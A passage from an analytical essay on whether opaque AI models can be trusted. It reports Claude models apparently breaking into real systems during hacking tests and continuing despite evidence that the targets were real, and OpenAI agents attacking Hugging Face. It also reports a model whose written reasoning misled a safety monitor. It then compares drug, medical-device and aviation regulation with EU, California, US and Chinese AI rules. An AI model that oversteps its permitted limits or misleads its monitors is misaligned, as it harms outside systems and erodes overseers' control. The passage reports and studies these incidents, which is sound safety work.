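In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and Anthropic said it had therefore mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. The company now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

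The main evidence came from restarting Mythos 5 partway through an incident, with some of its information altered. If the model had attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, stronger signs that the situation was real should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

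The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, and Anthropic cited this in July as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original result was probably lucky.

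Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits. Looking inside the models afterwards gave only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state.

Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

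### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes estimates of the risk that its models' misaligned behaviour will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it kept the "very low" rating for Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June.

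In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised the estimate to "low". It kept that rating in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model. In that model's system card, Anthropic explains that the incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The estimate was based partly on audits and monitoring, and the incidents had shown that Anthropic's models could do serious harm without either giving any warning. That is a good reason to have less confidence in the estimate, even though the incidents had not revealed a new route to catastrophe.

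The blogger thezvi thinks, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic should have drawn a stronger lesson. Part of Anthropic's case is that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly, yet it did not notice these intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This is a serious objection to the estimates made before August. The January intrusion involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so it had already happened when Anthropic rated that model's risk as very low. The record looked cleaner than it was because nobody had searched it properly. However, Anthropic considers the January intrusion the least worrying of the four, and knowing about it might not have changed the rating.

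Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably detected such behaviour in trials on the recorded incidents.

Neither "very low" nor "low" corresponds to a published probability, so readers cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold, or compare it with numerical limits like those Wasil and colleagues suggest.

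### The case for trusting the record

More than a billion people use AI, and no model has caused a catastrophe. This record is at least some evidence against hazards that ordinary conversations would trigger, since so many of those conversations have taken place.

Developers also learned from the failures. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic built a simulated version of its hacking exercises and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, a large improvement but still a high rate. Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

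The intrusions also happened in tests that deliberately left out safeguards found in released products. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from misusing its models for hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards the intrusions mainly as failures of containment, and argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. However, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation is also not enough for agents that need the internet for their work, as the UK institute's test showed.

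### Which failures were due to opacity

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether somebody who understood nothing about the model's weights could have prevented the harm.

| What happened | What ordinary engineering could have done | What opacity contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered its users | Test for flattery and take the testers' unease seriously | Nobody could read from the weights how the training changes had combined |
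| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Strengthen isolation, act on early warnings and remove impossible tasks | Nobody could tell from the models' internals how far they would go to pass a test |
| Claude models entered real systems | Check for internet access, state which targets were allowed and read the logs | Anthropic did not know how reckless the models were, and struggled to explain their behaviour afterwards |

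Most of the measures in the middle column take little work compared with understanding a network, and they would probably have prevented most of the harm. Reading every weight in Mythos 5 would not have revealed that a test environment was connected to the internet.

But the connection does not explain why Mythos 5 kept going when there was so much evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of the model, and the training for one included tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a job could not be done. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Later experiments suggested that more training on such tasks reduces biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version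 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic might have chosen better if researchers had been able to read the difference between the two versions. A more relevant behavioural test might also have been enough, since the company eventually measured the difference with one. In these cases, opacity mattered mainly because it left developers dependent on thinking of the right test. When they had not thought of it, only isolation and monitoring were left to protect outside systems from the model.

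### What the record leaves out

Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed or unreported. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, by linch, suggests that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role partly because Hugging Face had already made the incident public. Companies have no shared system for recording incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic logs.

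Outside investigations can be narrow, too. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly one week of activity. They could not question the model responsible for most of that activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Readers commenting on the report still objected that an investigation on these terms is not independent.

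The frequency of such behaviour is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what one counts. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. The company eventually searched about 481 million records of model activity, which makes the rate about 1 in 69 million. Its first search found six of those runs among 141,006 in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. In the simulated exercises, where the task had no permitted solution and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. Predicting harm in real use would require knowing how often users put a model in a comparable situation, which Anthropic says it does not know.

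Companies replace their models within months, so most experience in operation is with earlier ones. Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 in less than three months, and Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about the new model is somewhat weaker because employees had used it less. Earlier models can be a poor guide to later ones. In the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 21% to 39% for four of its predecessors.

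## Other products approved without being understood

Many products besides AI models have incomplete records of use, and people rely on them anyway. A spam filter, a video recommendation system or software that marks suspicious shadows on medical scans may be a neural network that nobody can read. Doctors' brains are also opaque, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. If opacity were enough to presume a product unsafe, all of these would be presumed unsafe. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much, meaning that it leads to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts, so something in it must be wrong.

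Public acceptance does not show that a product is safe. People may accept recommendation systems partly because any harm is spread thinly over many users and hard to trace. A defender of the argument from opacity could reply that society should have been stricter with these systems. That reply is much less plausible for drugs, because regulators examine the evidence for a drug before allowing its sale.

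### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Psychiatrists have used lithium for more than half a century to treat bipolar disorder, in which people swing between mania and depression. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mania in 1970 and for preventing relapses in 1974, but researchers are still not certain why it works. Aspirin reached the market long before modern approval rules, and doctors had prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain.

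Since 1962, American law has required a drug's maker to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The maker must also show that the drug is safe for the use on the label, but does not have to explain its mechanism.

A trial that Poul Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues published in 1970 shows how researchers can get such evidence without explaining how a drug works. Of 84 patients already on lithium, the team kept 45 on it and switched 39 to a placebo, without telling the patients which they were getting. Within about five months, 21 of the placebo patients had relapsed and none of the lithium patients had. If lithium made no difference, the chance that all 21 relapses would fall in the placebo group is about 1 in 500 million. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been broadly alike in everything else, including causes of relapse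 that nobody had thought of.

The result was limited because the patients had already been doing well on lithium, and stopping it suddenly can itself cause a relapse. The trial also studied patients under medical supervision, so it did not show that lithium is safe in general. The effective dose is close to a toxic one, so doctors have to monitor the level in a patient's blood. In the 1940s, several Americans died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt.

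A plausible mechanism is often weaker evidence than a trial. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of two supplements to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the control group.

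Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval, and about half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there. A regulator who presumed that new drugs work would often be wrong, even about drugs that had passed earlier tests. This failure rate is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the maker, whether or not anyone understands the drug. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, so anyone who wants to treat them like drugs needs another reason to expect danger.

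### AI medical devices

The FDA has authorised a lot of opaque software. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's list of AI-enabled devices grew from 1,451 in September 2025 to 1,614 in September 2026. Many of the listed devices analysed medical images, and none used generative AI or a large language model.

Few makers of these devices had to show that patients did better. The company IntuitionLabs sorted the FDA's list by type of application and found that 1,553 devices, or 96.2%, came through a route called 510(k). Only 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that 510(k) is for devices of moderate risk and requires a finding that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally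 on sale. For example, the maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might compare the program's accuracy with that of an older one.

Performance can worsen gradually if a regulator compares each new program only with the last one. Suppose the first program misses 5% of bleeds, and the regulator accepts each replacement if it misses at most one percentage point more than the program before it. After ten replacements, the program in use could miss 15% of bleeds, although no single increase looked serious.

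Follow-up studies of AI medical devices are scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The search linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow what happens to them. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that most of the studies measured diagnostic accuracy instead.

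The other 1,354 devices may still work. Some trials may have been impossible to link to a device, and a program that only measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a study of death rates. But Abulibdeh and colleagues' figures weaken the comparison with drugs, because they suggest that society often accepts opaque medical software without measuring the outcomes that were supposed to make understanding unnecessary.

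A model for pneumonia patients shows why accuracy on past records may not be enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which of these patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

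Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. Somebody could have found it by examining how the model made its predictions. A trial in which the predictions decided who got care might also have revealed it, but would have cost more and put patients at risk.

The FDA is still working out what to ask for when a device uses generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before they reach patients and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency also asked for comments on agents and on foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt to many uses.

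### Aircraft software

Aviation rules come closest to requiring that someone understand a product before it is used. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of critical software must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that tracing requirements to code, and code back to requirements, ensures that every line is there for a reason and that no requirement has been missed. Suppose one requirement is that an alarm must sound if an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes the code, and an engineer records the link. If a requirement has no matching code, the programmer has forgotten something, and if a line of code has no matching requirement, it may do something nobody asked for, such as silencing the alarm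 after ten seconds.

Engineers also record which code their tests have run. If they have tested every requirement and a line still has not run, either the tests are incomplete or the line has a purpose outside the requirements.

These checks lose their value for neural networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that a network's code is mostly simple arithmetic, which runs in much the same way whatever the input. In one earlier study, a single random input ran 100% of the code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which engineers cannot trace to particular requirements.

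However, the standard does not require full tracing for all software. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety, and it requires more understanding where a failure would do more harm. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network whose weights no longer change can already meet every objective for level D, because developers at that level do not have to trace the detailed design.

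The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to supplement tracing with what it calls learning assurance. Under EASA's *Concept Paper*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, a developer has to define the conditions in which a learned component should work, known as its operational design domain. For a camera system that finds runways, the domain might include only paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. The developer must then show that the training data are correct and represent those conditions, and that the component performs well on data it was not trained on and under small disturbances.

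*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the proposed third issue, describes the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can still check that the component produced it under conditions the evidence covers. At dusk the runway detector would be outside its domain, so the crew should not rely on it.

EASA acknowledges that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. In the second issue, it also said it would initially keep learned components out of the two most critical levels of airborne software and reconsider once it had more experience. EASA therefore limits what a component may do when assurance is weak, rather than presuming it safe or banning it.

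The proposed third issue would relax one part of this. According to the same summary, an AI system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for a requirement one level lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The proposal places artificial general intelligence outside what EASA can currently certify. It covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks can be.

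None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to public comments on them at the time of its September 2026 conference, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. European and American committees are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning, which was still a draft in early October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

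In a paper for aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) also proposed that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its outputs. People who rely on the tool without such a check should have evidence in proportion to the risk. Under this proposal, the same opaque tool could need approval in one office but not in another where its outputs are checked this way.

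### Accuracy or explanation

Philosophers have argued about these cases mostly in relation to medicine. Alex John London defended opaque medical AI in 2019. He argued that structural engineers can explain their decisions because they know nearly all the causes that determine whether a bridge stands. Doctors rarely know that much, and when they judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, they often rely on associations that they cannot fully describe and nobody else can inspect. London thought that careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations when knowledge of causes is this patchy. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to more deaths.

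London wanted regulators to restrict even an accurate system to the tasks it had been validated for, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would test it on varied data, compare it with ordinary care in trials and check it again as conditions changed. He also used the pneumonia network as an example. In his view it correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and he thought the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. This is a fair defence of the network, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ, and in that case a readable model helps.

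Cynthia Rudin, whose work on the COMPAS crime prediction tool was discussed earlier, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the 2019 published version of her paper. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted people to use models they can understand from the start rather than black boxes with explanations added later. She argued that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, while one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases.

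London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy, and Rudin argues that this is usually unnecessary when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of past arrests. London's objection does not apply where a readable model is just as accurate. Rudin's case is harder to make for photographs, because the most accurate models for them are generally opaque.

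Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of prejudice by looking at how doctors use a model's output. A less accurate tool can lead to better care if doctors are more willing to act on its warnings. To take invented figures, if an opaque tool catches 95 of every 100 tumours but doctors distrust it and act on only 60% of its warnings, they will treat 57 patients. If a readable tool catches 90 and doctors act on 90% of its warnings, they will treat 81. However, doctors might come to trust the opaque tool as its record grew.

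Explanations can also matter for reasons other than reliability. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch consider doctors who have a duty to follow an AI system because it is more accurate than they are. If nobody can say why the system recommends surgery, a patient has less information to weigh against their own wishes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

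Reading a model's internals does not automatically improve its results, either. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a small language model 400 short patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The model identified 65 of the hazards in its answers. A simple detector that read its activations did far better, ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. The researchers then tried to use this information to correct the answers. Their most successful method, shifting the activations, fixed 19 of the 79 misses but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct answers. Changing features from a sparse autoencoder fixed none of the misses.

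Better tools might do more, since the researchers trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases. A hospital could also use the detector as an alarm, but it would then have to judge the detector by its results, as it would any other medical test.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

The philosophical theory behind London's kind of argument is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, a person can learn the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied a version of the theory to medical AI in 2021. They look for signs of reliability such as testing, robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief in a diagnosis does not determine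 what a doctor should do about it.

The generality problem, a well-known difficulty for reliabilism, matters a great deal for AI. Any process belongs to many categories, and its reliability differs between them. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of all questions correctly, 95% of medical questions, and 70% of questions about rare drug interactions. If a user asks about a rare drug interaction, only the 70% figure is relevant. A thermometer and AlphaFold 2 each have one job, so it is fairly clear which record to consult, but for many of a general-purpose model's tasks, no record exists.

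### Human experts are opaque too

John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People accept a judge's reasons for a ruling, such as "the witness was unreliable", without asking how the judge's neurons produced it. They do so although psychologists have found that people often give reasons that did not cause their decisions. Zerilli and co-authors concluded that machines should not have to meet a higher standard of explanation than people do.

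Complete transparency is an unreasonable demand, but a chatbot does not meet the human standard just by giving reasons in plain English. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' intrusions was mistaken because the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. People also misreport their reasons, but other people have long experience of how human beings lie, panic, get tired and cover up mistakes, and share most of the needs and limitations that lead to those failures. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that is a few months old.

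Society also tests human experts rather than presuming they are competent. A surgeon has to pass exams and operate under supervision for years, and can later be sued or lose their licence. One reason for the supervision is that people sometimes behave better during an exam than at work.

Another difference is that a company can run the same model in many places. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals relies on a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot. About 10 hospitals will have a problem, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If the hospitals instead share one model with a 1% chance of such a blind spot, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the problem and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A regulator could reasonably be stricter about the model even if it were no more opaque than a doctor.

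### When outcomes can replace understanding

These comparisons suggest five conditions under which people can rely on good outcomes without knowing what produced them. Three come from the statistics of clean records: the trials must resemble real use, the product must stay the same, and it must not behave differently when tested. The product must also keep doing the same job, and any harm must be limited and something people can undo or stop in time.

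| Condition | Spam filter | Diagnostic program with fixed weights | Lithium | Frontier model in general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the approved use | No |
| Representative trials | Mostly, until spammers change tactics | Often uncertain for other hospitals | Largely, for supervised patients | No |
| Bounded and reversible harm | Yes | Bounded, but a missed illness can be fatal | Bounded, but an overdose can be fatal | Not in the worst cases |
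| Unchanging product | No | Yes | Yes | Seldom for long |
| No reaction to being tested | Yes | Yes | Yes, if patients do not know who gets it | No |

The spam filter fails one condition, because its maker keeps retraining it, and only partly meets another. People can still rely on it because low stakes can make up for weak evidence, and the worst ordinary result is a lost message, which they can often recover from the junk folder. The diagnostic program and lithium can kill, so makers and doctors have to be more careful about the other conditions, for example by checking whether a program trained in one hospital works in another.

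Lithium's entry for reactions to testing needs explanation because it is the patients who react to being in a trial, often feeling better merely because they expect to. Medical researchers solve this by giving some patients a placebo and keeping everyone unaware of who got which. The equivalent for an AI model would be a test that it could not distinguish from real use. Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness showed that developers do not yet have a reliable one.

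A frontier model in general use does badly on all five conditions. Opacity makes these shortcomings harder to fix, because nobody can read the model to find out how it will handle an unfamiliar task or whether it is behaving differently during a test. But a diagnostic program does much better on the same conditions, even though it may be just as hard to read.

The scores also depend on how people use a model. Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model only to sort letters into ten categories. It keeps the same weights, limits the output to a category number, and has clerks check a random sample every day. The task is fixed, the sample comes from real use, and a misfiled letter does little damage, so the insurer can rely on outcomes without understanding the network, even if it could not do so for the same model with a bank account and internet access.

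### Who already has to prove safety

The objection succeeds against the claim that opacity alone is enough to put the burden of proving safety on the maker. If it were, the maker of a spam filter would have to prove the filter safe before anyone could use it. Makers can also bear this burden for products they understand. A drug company has to run trials even if it knows exactly how its drug works, and the maker of conventional flight software has to produce evidence of safety even though programmers can read the code. In these industries the burden depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do and whether the people at risk could protect themselves.

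Opacity mostly affects how a maker can meet that burden. The maker of lithium could not explain how the drug worked, so it needed trials. A developer of flight software can point to traced code, but EASA asks the developer of a learned component for evidence about data and operating conditions.

Lithium is opaque, and doctors prescribe it only because somebody showed that it worked and regulators approved it. People who defend frontier models by comparing them to drugs and aircraft should therefore accept that AI developers can fairly be asked for similar evidence. Lithium also poses a difficulty for advocates of strict rules, because it would have failed the test Miotti proposes, which is that developers show their most powerful systems are well understood.

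Several other features of frontier models could justify a burden that opacity alone does not. Some models could contribute to very large or irreversible harm. People use them for tasks that nobody tested, attackers look for prompts that make them fail, and every copy of a model has the same faults. Companies replace models before they have much of a track record, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. These features vary by model and use, and people can investigate most of them without understanding the whole network.

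## What existing rules presume

Drug companies need permission before they sell a new medicine. AI developers mostly don't need permission to release a new model, but many have other legal duties. Suppose a company has trained a model that is more capable than any before it and has passed the company's tests, but its researchers can explain only part of how it works. Whether the company may release the model depends on which kind of duty the law imposes.

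A duty to disclose requires a company to publish certain information. If it honestly reports that it can't explain the model, it has complied and may release it. Under a duty to assess, the company must study the risks and judge whether they are acceptable, but it usually makes that judgement itself. Only an approval requirement lets someone else stop the release by withholding consent.

A rule can require testing without requiring approval. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, be required to evaluate the most advanced models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. A model that took unusually long to evaluate could therefore reach the public before CAISI had finished evaluating it.

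### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities, to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to a statement by the EU safety code's drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The presumption applies before anyone has found a danger, but it determines only which duties a developer has, not whether the developer may release the model.

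The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that signs it promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles the last step of the argument from opacity, except that the company sets the criteria and applies them itself. Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

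The Code lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Companies must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessments, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. Evaluators should have access to a model's activations "as appropriate", but the Code does not require anyone to explain how the network works. The company in the example could complete its assessment with behavioural tests alone.

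The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. However, it concludes there only that companies should consider current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks.

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. This comes closer to requiring that a system be understood than anything in the Code, which covers a separate category of models. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

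### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one

A company that has signed the Code can skip some of the work for a model that resembles one already considered safe. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
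- The company has "sufficient visibility" into characteristics such as the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, and the company knows of no difference likely to materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability are allowed if they add no material risk.

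*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, the clause can apply to Sonnet. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators to test Sonnet for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may not have to publish summaries of its safety reports either.

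This is a conditional presumption of safety, and one of its conditions, visibility, is very easy to meet. The European Commission's text says: "Such visibility is assumed for all models developed by the Signatory itself". The Code also assumes visibility if a company has all the information needed for a full assessment of another developer's model, including the parameters. The condition therefore deals with restricted access but not with opacity, because a company that holds a model's weights is assumed to know the model well enough even if nobody can say what the weights do.

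That assumption is weakest for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. Anthropic built Mythos 5 and had all of its weights, but it learned how reckless the model could be only by investigating the break-ins. A reference model can lose its status after such a discovery. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Companies replace models so quickly that the model might no longer be in use by that deadline.

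The clause is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a model has no more knowledge of biology than an earlier one and equally strong safeguards, it probably won't give much more help to someone planning a poisoning. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence about loss of control, because further training can change a model's behaviour without raising its scores. Companies must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, but it is hard to set one for a tendency nobody has noticed.

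The clause shouldn't help the company in the example, since its model is more capable than any reference. It mainly reduces the work for smaller or less advanced models.

### California

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report certain incidents to the state and can be fined for breaking the law or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

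No official has to approve a release. The company in the example could publish its framework, report that it understands little of the model's inner workings, and release the model anyway. These disclosures might inform the public, but the law does not require the company to learn more about the model.

The reporting duty also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. One reason may be that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 separately covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

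### The US government

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing, and argues that courts would have blocked any attempt to impose it without an act of Congress. Formally, the company in the example could release its model without consulting the federal government.

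In practice, the government soon intervened. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the administration had pressured OpenAI to do this.

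*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". This seems to describe its effect fairly, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to seek the government's consent first.

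A licence applicant can normally find out what it has to prove, but the Trump administration has not published its framework for AI model release, which it reportedly finished in early August. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which developers cannot recall after release.

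The order was aimed at cybersecurity risks, and officials have not publicly cited a lack of understanding of the models as a reason for it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic's models were apparently withdrawn because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The article criticises the decision as arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. But they were responding to a reported fault, which is consistent with a presumption of safety. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 looks more like a presumption of danger, although no criteria were published, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would have had to show for a wider release.

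Another voluntary agreement is the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A formal licensing law for AI models might have to put the burden of proof on the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must prove that a film is not protected speech before banning it. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning applies to AI models. If they treated a model's output as protected speech, officials might have to justify each refusal of a license, and the model's opacity might not be a sufficient reason.

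### China

Since 2023, companies in China that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly cover the content the services produce. Broader rules may follow. According to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement does not settle who will have to prove what, or whether inspectors will examine a model's internals.

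### Amodei's proposal

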